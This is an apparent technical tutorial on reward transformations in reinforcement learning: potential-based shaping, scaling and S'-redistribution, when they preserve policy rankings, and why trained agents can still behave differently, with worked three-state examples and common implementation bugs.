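# Reward transformations that preserve the ranking of policies, and whether trained agents behave the same under them

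## What is being asked, and what would count as the same behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers often change reward functions. They add hints to speed up learning, rescale the numbers to keep a neural network stable, or replace a hand-written rule with one estimated from human judgements. Some of these changes preserve the ranking of all possible policies. A policy is a way of acting in the environment, and policies are ranked by the total reward each would earn on average.

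Preserving the ranking of policies when transforming a reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce the same agent. The ranking depends only on the reward and the environment, while the trained policy also depends on the algorithm and the experience used in training.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) describes an agent that must cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A line of lava with a single gap lies in between, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. With the plain reward, the agent earns something only on reaching the goal, and a little more if it gets there quickly. The shaped reward adds an extra amount at every step, calculated from the agent's straight-line distance to the goal. This is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward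 for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor defined below. Shaping of this form preserves the ranking of policies. Each reward was tested in ten runs, with the same learning code, settings and random seeds. Over the first 500,000 steps of training, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava with the plain reward and 53.3% with the shaped one.

The potential has to be zero wherever an episode truly ends, and here it is negative everywhere else. So halfway to the goal, a step into the lava immediately adds about +0.5 to the reward, while the best step towards the goal adds about +0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is the same whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, so lava never becomes the better choice. But a nearly random policy early in training doesn't yet reflect that total. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derived the prediction of extra deaths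 from this argument, though they class the measured death rates as exploratory. The ranking of policies may not be preserved exactly, because the experiment cut episodes off after 324 steps, where the potential is not zero. This can change the gap between two policies' returns by up to about 0.08, so policies closer together than that may swap places.

Skalse points out in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that "reinforcement learning" names both a problem and a set of algorithms for solving it. Theorems about the ranking of policies are about the problem. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes the same point when it calls the result that the optimal policies stay the same "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". A bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, or direct exploration away from the useful parts of the environment,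 even though the theorem still holds.

### Terms and notation

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. The notation mostly follows *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

- Markov decision process: (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ), that is, a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule τ(s, a) giving the probabilities of the next state, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ.
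- Policy: π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s.
- Discount factor: γ, between 0 and 1; a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value.
- Return: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the discounted sum of rewards along one run through the environment.
- Expected return of a policy: J(π) = E[G], averaged over starting states, the policy's own randomness and the environment's.
- State value: Vπ(s), the expected return from state s onwards under π.
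- Action value: Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′)], the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards.
- Advantage: Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), how much better action a is than what π does on average in s.
- Policy ordering: π₁ ranks at least as high as π₂ when J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂).
- Regret: J(π⋆) − J(π), what π loses compared with an optimal policy π⋆.

To get a feel for the discount factor: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84. (The example comes from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).)

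An order-preserving transformation changes the reward but leaves the ordering of all policies unchanged. An optimality-preserving transformation keeps the set of optimal policies but may reorder the other policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ordering in a given environment exactly when one can turn the first into the second using potential shaping, positive scaling (multiplying every reward by the same positive constant) and S'-redistribution (changing how reward depends on the next state while keeping its expected value for every state and action).

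The numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but preserves the ranking. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with nearly identical values that rank all policies in opposite orders.

### How the algorithms learn

Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and read the policy off the estimates. The standard example is Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a), watches one transition from s to s′ with reward r, and makes the update

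Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η is a small step size. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error: the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The better-informed one contains another estimate, Q(s′, a′), and researchers call this practice bootstrapping. It makes learning faster, and it also lets errors in one state's value spread to its neighbours.

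The agent still has to try actions that look inferior to find out whether they are. An ε-greedy rule takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one with probability ε. Boltzmann exploration gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a temperature. With two actions worth 4.9 and 5.1, ε = 0.1 and T = 1, the ε-greedy rule picks the better action 95% of the time and the Boltzmann rule 55%. Both are advantage-based policies, meaning they depend only on differences between action values within a state, so adding 100 to both values doesn't change the action probabilities under either rule.

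Policy-gradient methods learn the policy directly instead of deriving it from values. They write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, run it, and shift the parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Returns are noisy, so the shifts are noisy too. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by training a second function, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates V(s), and each action is credited only with the return it brought beyond that estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm in the lava experiment, is an actor-critic method that also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

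In a small problem, a table can hold one entry for every state and action. Larger problems need function approximation, in which a neural network or other parametrised model replaces the table, and an update for one state changes the outputs for others. Guarantees are weaker with function approximation. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning may diverge, while policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common policy classes. A local optimum can be anywhere in the policy ordering.

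### Five senses of "same behaviour"

Suppose two agents train on two rewards that rank policies the same way. The claim that the agents "behave the same" could mean any of the following, listed roughly from most to least demanding.

1. Identical updates on identical experience. Give both learners the same sequence of states and actions, each with its own rewards, and after every update they assign the same probabilities to actions. Their internal value estimates may still differ.
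2. The same distribution of trained policies over random seeds. Individual runs may come out differently, but over many runs both rewards produce each policy equally often.
3. The same final return. The trained agents earn equally much, measured by one common reward, perhaps by different routes.
4. The same conduct during training. The agents improve at the same speed and make the same mistakes equally often along the way.
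5. The same conduct in situations that training did not contain.

Sense 1 (identical updates) implies all the others, because two learners that start from the same policy and draw the same random numbers will take the same first action, arrive in the same next state, make the same update, and so on until training stops. It is also the sense that can be settled by algebra. For an actor-critic learner, Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that if the critic under the shaped reward holds V(s) − Φ(s) where the critic under the original reward holds V(s), the potential cancels out of the TD error and the updates are the same. The cancellation requires zero potential at terminal states, correct bootstrapping at the time limit, and unnormalised rewards, though their own experiment normalised rewards. A critic also does not normally start with the −Φ term and has to learn it from what the agent observes.

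Sense 2 (the distribution over seeds) is needed because two runs on the same reward differ when their seeds differ. Comparing one run with another therefore can't show that a change in reward caused a difference in behaviour, and firm conclusions take many runs. In a version of the grid task with a wall instead of lava and a 5×5 field of view, 3 of 10 runs with a potential based on shortest-path distance never learned to reach the goal, compared with 0 of 10 with the plain reward. This is at most a hint that shaping hurts, because the authors' corrected test on the learning curves gives p = 0.22.

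Whether two rewards produce the same behaviour can depend on which sense of "same behaviour" is used. In the lava task with the 5×5 view, agents trained on the plain reward and agents trained on the straight-line potential both finished with an average success rate of 0.71. Their average success over the course of training was also nearly equal, at 0.44 and 0.45. But 18.7% of early training episodes ended in lava under one reward and 58.2% under the other. This difference in conduct during training (sense 4) doesn't matter in a simulator, but for a robot that learns on real hardware it would matter more than the final score.

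The senses below sense 1 are not strictly ordered from strongest to weakest. Equal distributions of trained policies imply equal final returns, but training can still reach those policies in different ways. Equal distributions also imply equal behaviour in new situations only if the comparison includes what the policies would do in states that training never reached.

Sense 5 (new situations) raises a separate difficulty, because two rewards can be equivalent in one environment but not in another. For example, suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either case, and another gives 2 for x and 0 for y. The expected reward is 1 under both, so the two functions differ only by S'-redistribution and rank all policies alike. In an environment where the action always leads to y, the first function still gives 1 but the second gives 0. *Invariance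 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this: wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, S'-redistribution in the first can give the expected reward in the second any values at all. This result concerns the rewards, so it matters when an agent is trained again in the new environment. If finished agents are carried over unchanged, neither reward updates them further, and any difference in their behaviour has to come from the policies they learned in training.

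### Where approximation comes in

Most of these distinctions would matter little if training always ended at an optimal policy. Approximate optimisation is training that may not reach one, and four sources of it are relevant here. The model class may be unable to represent the right values or the right policy. There may be too little data, or it may come from only part of the environment. The algorithm may have a short look-ahead, so it responds more to rewards over the next few steps than to the full return. Preprocessing may change the rewards before the learner receives them, for example by dividing them by a running estimate of their scale.

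The lava experiment had all four sources of difference at once. The policy was a network without memory that received only a small window of the grid. Each update used 1,024 steps of experience. PPO's advantage estimate weighted later TD errors by a factor that halves about every eleven steps, and the software normalised rewards throughout. This is ordinary practice, and the settings were published defaults for this kind of grid task, but with all four sources present it is hard to tell which one produced a given difference.

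### Why this matters for reward learning

For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward function, so designers estimate one from data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers it from demonstrations of the desired behaviour; other methods ask people which of two behaviours they prefer. The trouble is that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind does not separate them. Skalse and colleagues work out how much freedom remains with infinite data:

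- If the demonstrator is an expert who takes better actions more often but sometimes slips, in the Boltzmann manner described above, the demonstrations fix the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
- If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and shows every optimal action, they fix it only up to optimality-preserving transformations.
- If people compare whole trajectories, with the same Boltzmann kind of error, what remains is potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, plus arbitrary rewards for transitions the agent can never reach.

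So a learned reward may contain the same transformations that look like a mathematical curiosity in the lava grid, even though nobody chose them.

Under Skalse and Abate's test, an application tolerates the leftover ambiguity in the reward if every reward function that fits the data gives the same output. Computing an optimal policy passes this test for the standard models of demonstrators when the designer uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, but it is not guaranteed to pass in a new environment. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) also shows that when the demonstrator weights future rewards by something other than γᵗ, the demonstrations generally do not determine the correct optimal policy. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* is motivated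 by the same concern, that the algorithm may recover a reward that fits the feedback but still fails in use.

But "computing an optimal policy" is an exact calculation, and a designer with a neural network and a fixed budget isn't doing that. The test is much harder to pass when an actual training run replaces the calculation, because the output then depends on the algorithm too. Skalse and colleagues address part of this problem. Since practical algorithms often miss the global optimum, they suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy ordering and not only the policies at the top. This advice is sensible but limited, because the two rewards in the lava grid had almost exactly the same ordering.

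## Which reward changes leave the ranking of policies unchanged?

Potential shaping preserves the ranking because the extra rewards cancel. What the agent gains on entering a state, it pays back on leaving. To see this, take any run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the shaping rewards over its T steps, discounting them like ordinary rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

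The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two terms cancel. The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state, leaving only the terms for the first and last states, as in any telescoping sum.

Now suppose that episodes never end. With γ below 1 and finitely many states, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The environment draws the starting state before the agent has done anything, so no policy can influence this term. Averaging over starting states gives, for every policy π,

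J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the ranking and the differences in expected return between policies stay the same. The sum cancels no matter how the agent picks its actions, so the result also covers agents with memory and agents that see only part of the environment, like the one in the lava grid.

The same argument works from any state, not only the starting one. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) derives Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s) for every policy. The values of all actions in a state fall by the same Φ(s), so the differences between them don't change.

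### An example with three states

An agent starts in state A. From there it can go to the exit G and earn 5, or move to state B and earn nothing. From B it can go to the exit and earn 10, or move back to A and earn nothing. Reaching G ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 6 and Φ(G) = 0.

| Transition | Plain reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
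| A to G | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 3.4 |
| B to G | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2 | −4.2 |

Going straight to the exit (the direct route) has a return of 5 with the plain reward and 3 with the shaped one. Going through B (the detour) has a plain return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and a shaped return of 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7. Moving between A and B forever (the loop) has a plain return of 0. With the shaped reward, each round trip is worth 3.4 − 0.9 × 4.2 = −0.38, and the discounted sum over all round trips is −0.38/(1 − 0.81) = −2. Shaping therefore lowers all three returns by 2, which is Φ(A).

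Now suppose the designer keeps the bonus of 3.4 for moving from A to B but drops the deductions. The direct route earns 5, the detour 12.4 and the loop 3.4/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 17.9, so the best policy is now to walk back and forth between A and B forever.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a real training run that went wrong in this way. The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. It received a reward for driving towards the goal but no punishment for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm report that the agent kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen reduces the problem to a line of states where every step gives a reward of −1, every step towards the goal adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one step back then earn a net +1,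 and without discounting the agent can collect that forever. If the 3 comes from a potential instead, the backward step loses 3 and the two steps total −2, as they did before shaping.

### In what sense is the form necessary?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and showed that several well-known shaping bugs came from bonuses that were not differences of a potential. They also proved a converse that is easy to overstate. Any transformation other than potential shaping or positive scaling "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment.

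A bonus that isn't a difference of potentials changes the optimal policy in at least one environment, but not necessarily in the designer's. For example, adding 0.1 to the reward for going from A to G doesn't change the optimal policy above, because 5.1 is still below 9. If the direct route's reward had been 8.95, the same bonus would have made that route optimal. So a designer who knows nothing about the environment should use only differences of potentials, while one who knows a lot about it has more freedom.

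According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues also assumed complete transition dynamics to prove the converse, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions.

### The full set of order-preserving changes

A designer usually wants to know which rewards are equivalent in one particular environment. Skalse and colleagues determined which reward changes preserve the set of optimal policies there, but left the whole ranking to future work. Skalse and Abate (2023) then proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward change preserves the ranking if and only if it is a combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling, in any order. The shaping must use the environment's discount factor γ, and the redistribution must use its transition rule τ.

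The proof starts by separating what a policy does from what the reward pays. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s. Let dπ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π does so, with an occurrence at step t counting γᵗ. Then

J(π) = Σ dπ(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The reward enters only through its expectation r, so S'-redistribution can't change J at all.

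The formula is also linear in d. If two linear functions J₁ and J₂ rank all the possible d's in the same order, then J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a. This step requires the policies to cover enough directions in the space of d's, and most of Skalse and Abate's work goes into showing that they do. Scaling the reward by a produces the factor a, and a potential equal to −b at every starting state and 0 elsewhere produces the shift b.

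The remaining case is pairs of rewards with exactly the same J, which Skalse and Abate handle by counting dimensions. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| expected rewards, but a policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. From this they work out that the rewards sharing a given J form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. Potentials that average zero over the starting states also have |S| − 1 free values, so shaping with them accounts for every change to the expected rewards that leaves J the same.

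The three-state example shows how little of a reward matters for the ranking. If Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10, the best returns available from A and B, the shaped rewards become 0 for the correct actions, A to B and B to G, and penalties for the two mistakes, −4 for A to G and −1.9 for B to A. (Klassen suggests approximating this potential in practice, since it makes every optimal value zero and learning easy.) Any reward under which the detour is the only optimal policy reduces to two such penalties. Two of these rewards rank all policies alike exactly when their penalties are in the same ratio.

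The seemingly harmless bonus of 0.1 on the direct route reduces the loss from taking that route from 4 to 3.9, while the loss from returning from B to A stays at 1.9. The ratio of the two losses changes, so some pair of policies must have swapped places. For example, a policy that always moves from A to B, and at B exits with probability 0.195 and otherwise returns to A, earns about 5.04. The direct route earned less than this before the bonus (5) and earns more after it (5.1).

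### What the theorem assumes

This pair also shows why the theorem has to include policies that act at random in the ranking. The three non-random policies have the same order before and after the bonus: detour, direct route, loop. If the ranking included only those three, the bonus would preserve it despite being outside the three permitted kinds of change. There are only finitely many non-random policies that depend on the current state alone, so small changes to a reward often leave their order unchanged.

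Skalse and Abate assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state. If some states were unreachable, a designer could change their rewards arbitrarily without affecting any policy's return.

They also allow γ = 1 in their definitions, but the proof relies on the d's adding up to 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite when γ = 1, so it establishes the theorem only for γ below 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates the theorem with γ strictly between 0 and 1. For undiscounted tasks that end, the telescoping argument still shows that shaping preserves the ranking of policies if the potential is zero at the end, but the "only if" half needs a separate proof.

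Changing the starting distribution changes the constant E[Φ(s₀)], but the new constant is still the same for every policy. Skalse and Abate note that rewards that were equivalent before the change remain equivalent after it.

Whether a reward change preserves the ranking can depend on the transition rule, because S'-redistribution depends on it. But even rewards that agree on the ranking under every possible transition rule can differ by more than shaping and scaling, as an example from Skalse and Abate shows. Let action a₁ in state s₁ be the only source of reward. One reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂; the other gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. Under any transition rule, both functions give a positive expected reward for taking a₁ in s₁ (or zero, if a₁ always leads elsewhere), so they rank policies alike. But the first function gives twice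 as much reward as the second if a₁ always leads back to s₁, and half as much if it always leads to s₂, so no single scale factor works in both environments.

Some software requires rewards to depend only on the state and the action. The shaping term contains Φ(s′), so it doesn't fit that format unless Φ is the same everywhere. Skalse and Abate point out that shaping followed by S'-redistribution does fit. The designer adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where the expectation is over the next states. This preserves the ranking of policies, but computing the expectation requires knowing the transition probabilities.

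### Preserving only the optimum

Optimality-preserving transformations form a much larger class. To build one from a reward R₁, pick any function ψ of the state, which will serve as the new optimal value function. Then choose R₂ so that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies if and only if a transformation of this kind turns one into the other. The condition fixes what optimal actions pay once ψ is chosen, and lets every other action pay any smaller amount.

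In the three-state example, this means that the losses of 4 and 1.9 can become any two positive numbers. For instance, cutting the loss from taking the direct route from 4 to 0.5 raises its return from 5 to 8.5. The detour is still best, but the direct route now ranks above every policy that earned between 5 and 8.5 without ever taking it. How much return an agent loses because of this new ranking depends on how close training gets to the optimum.

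Having the same optimal actions is a much coarser equivalence than having the same ranking of policies, as a count from Skalse and Abate's proofs illustrates. With two actions available in each of the states A and B, there are only (2² − 1)² = 9 possible sets of optimal actions, but infinitely many rankings of policies.

### Constant shifts

Adding the same number c to every reward looks different from shaping, but it is the special case Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) for all s. The shaping term is then γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the potential is −100 everywhere and every return rises by 100. (At γ = 1 the formula divides by zero, and no potential gives a constant shift.)

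This works only if episodes never end. Otherwise an episode of N steps collects c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), and the agent can collect more or less of it by choosing how long the episode lasts. In the three-state example, where γ = 0.9, the shift can change the best policy in either direction:

| Shift per step | Direct route | Detour | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| +2 | 7 | 12.8 | 20 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.5 | −50 |

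A bonus of 2 per step makes it best never to finish, and a penalty of 5 makes it best to finish at once. The designer can correct this by also adjusting the reward for the last step. Suppose Φ is c/(γ − 1) in A and B but 0 at the exit. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 2 to the reward for each ordinary step and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to the reward for the last step, which is the discounted total of a bonus of 2 that continues forever. Every policy's return then rises by exactly 20, so the ranking stays the same.

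### Conditions that code often breaks

Several common bugs are like the constant shift. The formula in the code looks like potential shaping, but a premise of the theorem is missing, so the ranking changes. Even a perfect planner with unlimited computing time would find the best policy for the changed ranking. Better optimisation therefore can't fix these errors and may make them more visible.

The best-known way that potential-based shaping can change the ranking of policies involves the potential at the end of an episode. When a run stops in state s_N after N steps, the telescoping sum of shaping rewards leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), and the agent's actions influence both N and s_N. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, one with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other with reward 100 and potential 10. From a state with potential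 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The exit with reward 0 therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically any discount factor a designer would choose.

Even with only one exit, a positive potential there can change the ranking of policies when γ is below 1, because it adds more to the return if the agent reaches the exit sooner. If the exit in the three-state example had potential 50 instead of 0, the direct route would have a shaped return of 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48 and the detour 7 + 0.81 × 50 = 47.5, which reverses their order. This mistake is easy to make because potentials are supposed to measure progress, so it seems that the goal should have the highest one. The goal in Klassen's bicycle example has a potential of 9, which is harmless only because there is no discounting and every run that finishes does so in the same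 state.

The remedy is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ remarks that Ng and colleagues had considered the shaping reward for leaving a goal state, which never arises in practice, but not the goal's own potential, which affects the shaping reward for entering it. He had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the final step to zero, but reports that this doesn't work. It only moves the remainder back one state. With Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = −3, for example, the detour would lose 4.7 on its first step and nothing on its last, ending with 4.3, which is less than the 5 the direct route would keep.

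The theorem for endless episodes needs no such rule, because a terminal state in that setting is one the agent never leaves. A nonzero potential there adds (γ − 1)Φ(s_N) to the reward at every later step. The discounted sum of these additions is −γᴺΦ(s_N), which cancels the remainder. A simulator that ends the episode at the terminal state leaves out these additions, so the remainder stays.

**Time limits** cause the same problem less obviously. Most training code cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps, and Grześ counts whatever state the episode stops in as terminal. The remainder is large for short episodes. At γ = 0.99, the factor γᴺ is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. This remainder is why the ranking in the lava grid may not be preserved exactly.

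If the time limit is part of the task, setting the potential of the last state to zero again preserves the ranking. Grześ stresses that this applies only to the run that ends there, and the state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. However, a learner that can't observe the time will find that the same transition sometimes adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and sometimes only −Φ(s). If the time limit is just a convenience and the real task continues past it, the learner should treat the cut-off as an interruption and bootstrap from the value of the last state.

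An algorithm can also create endings that the task doesn't have. Grześ's examples include R-max, which learns a model of the environment and treats states it hasn't explored enough as terminal, even when the task is endless. Planners that simulate the future only to a fixed depth have an ending at that depth. They may need a nonzero potential there to estimate the value of what lies beyond. Grześ cites a result by Eck and colleagues that such shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only as the depth approaches infinity.

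**The discount factor** must be the same in the shaping term and in the return. Suppose that the designer computes the shaping reward with γ₁ but the agent maximises a return discounted by γ₂. The terms no longer cancel completely, and the total becomes

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …].

In effect, the agent receives an extra (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) every time it enters a state s′. This mistake usually comes from writing the bonus as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no discount, and then training with γ = 0.99. The agent then receives an extra hundredth of a state's potential each time it enters that state. Each extra reward is small, but they add up if the agent finds a high-potential state where it can stay.

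In the three-state example, leaving the discount out of the shaping term doesn't change the ranking with the original potential, but it does with one ten times as large, Φ(A) = 20 and Φ(B) = 60. The returns are then −15 for the direct route, −5 for the detour and about +21 for the loop, so the loop ranks first. With the correct discount, the returns are −15, −11 and −20, each exactly 20 below its value without shaping, and the loop ranks last. If the potential is negative, such as minus the distance to a goal, leaving out the discount instead penalizes every step spent far from the goal, which can make it attractive to end the episode early.

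Skalse and Abate prove that if the two discount factors differ and the agent's actions have any influence on where it goes next, some potential function will change the optimal policy. That potential may have to be large, so a slight mismatch with a modest potential can still leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### Potentials that change over time or depend on the action

The potential Φ can change during training, so a designer can improve it, for example as estimates of the state values get better. *Reward Shaping* credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with the extension to time-varying potentials. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where the agent was in s at time t and arrives in s′ at time t′. The sum still telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀), provided the potential stays bounded and is zero at the end of an episode.

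The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the one used when it entered, though. Suppose that Φ(B) is 6 when the agent arrives from A, and an update lowers it to 1 before the agent leaves. If the code uses the latest potential for both terms, the shaping reward for going back to A is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = +0.8 instead of 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2. The agent keeps 5 units of reward that it should have lost. An isolated error of this kind won't matter much, but a potential that tends to fall between arrival and departure would reward the agent for moving around.

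Potentials can also depend on the action, which lets a designer express a preference for certain actions as well as states. The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. But the discounted sum of these rewards now telescopes to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The value of every action shifts by its own potential, so that Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and comparing actions by Q′ can favor the wrong one. Suppose that in state A, moving to B is worth 9 and going to the exit is worth 5. With potentials of 6 and 0, the learned values are 3 and 5, so the agent would wrongly choose the exit. It has to add Φ back before choosing an action.

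Dynamic potential-based advice, which turns any advice into shaping, has an error at this point. The advice is an arbitrary bonus for particular actions, such as the one that sent the bicycle in circles. The method learns an action-dependent potential during training, adjusting it until γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average. This was claimed to leave the optimal policy unchanged without any correction, because the bias in the values is the initial potential, which can be zero.

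Behboudian and colleagues traced the flaw to the bias in an action's value, which is the potential at the time the agent evaluates the action. By then, Φ has moved away from zero. Solving the averaging condition shows that −Φ(s, a) becomes the expected discounted sum of all advice from that point on. The learned value Q − Φ is then the ordinary value plus the value of the advice, which is what the agent would have learned if the designer had added the bonus directly to the reward. An agent advised to move from A to B, with a bonus of 3.4 each time, would again prefer the loop. Adding Φ back to the learned value corrects the choice of action, but the advice then no longer influences that choice.

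## What does an unchanged ranking guarantee short of the optimum?

Training usually stops before the agent is optimal, so a designer who changes the reward needs to know how much return a nearly optimal policy can lose. For order-preserving transformations the answer is exact. Because potential shaping lowers every expected return by E[Φ(s₀)], a policy's gap to the best policy π⋆ doesn't change:

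J′(π⋆) − J′(π) = J(π⋆) − J(π).

A policy within ε of optimal for the shaped reward is therefore within ε of optimal for the original one. If the designer also multiplies all rewards by c, every gap in expected return scales by c, so a policy within ε of optimal for the new reward is within ε/c of optimal for the original. S'-redistribution does not change expected returns, so these two rules cover every order-preserving transformation.

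In the three-state example, the direct route earns 4 less than the detour both before shaping (5 against 9) and after it (3 against 7). If the designer multiplies the rewards by 0.01, the gap shrinks to 0.04. A training run that stops within 0.05 of the best return can then settle on the direct route, which still earns 4 less in the original units, so the tolerance has to shrink along with the rewards.

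A policy's percentage of the best return can change even when the ranking doesn't. The direct route earns 56% of the best return with the plain reward and 43% with the shaped one. If Φ(A) is 9, the best shaped return is 0 and the percentage is undefined. A safer measure is the loss from the best return, divided by the gap between the best and worst returns. For the direct route this is 4/9, or 44%, under every order-preserving transformation.

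The constant E[Φ(s₀)] cancels only between policies that start from the same distribution of states. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that if the starting distributions differ, some potential reverses the order of the two returns. In the three-state example, a run that starts in B and exits earns 10 and the detour from A earns 9, but with the shaped reward they earn 4 and 7. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had this problem when they measured the distance between rewards by correlating the returns of whole episodes. Two equivalent rewards should have a distance of 0, but this method gave 0.56 because the episodes began in random states.

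### Many policies are nearly optimal

The ε result applies to a policy that training has already produced. It doesn't determine which policy training will produce, and policies within the same ε can act quite differently. In the three-state example, take ε = 1, so that any policy earning at least 8 qualifies. One such policy takes the direct exit from A a quarter of the time and never turns back at B. Another never takes the direct exit, but turns back at B 39% of the time. Two training runs could end at these two policies.

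An unchanged ranking also doesn't make training reach the same ε under both rewards. Training on the shaped reward might end within 0.1 of the optimum and training on the plain reward within 5, or the other way round. The result only converts each of these gaps from one reward to the other.

### Why preserve more than the best policy?

Consider three policies and two reward functions.

| Policy | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 |
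|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 9 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 9 |

Both rewards make X the best policy, so a perfect optimiser does equally well with either. Suppose the designer cares about reward 1, and the learner stops at the second-best policy. Training on reward 1 then gives Y, which scores 1 less than X. Training on reward 2 gives Z, which scores 1 less than X under reward 2 but 10 less under reward 1.

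The same thing can happen whenever a transformation preserves only the optimal policies. Let ℓ(s, a) be the return lost by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping with the optimal values turns the expected reward for each action into −ℓ(s, a), so a policy's regret is the sum of dπ(s, a) · ℓ(s, a) over all states and actions, where dπ(s, a) is again the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. If a new reward has the same optimal actions but different losses ℓ₂, and ℓ(s, a) ≤ k · ℓ₂(s, a) for every state and action, then a policy within ε of optimal for the new reward is within kε of optimal for the original.

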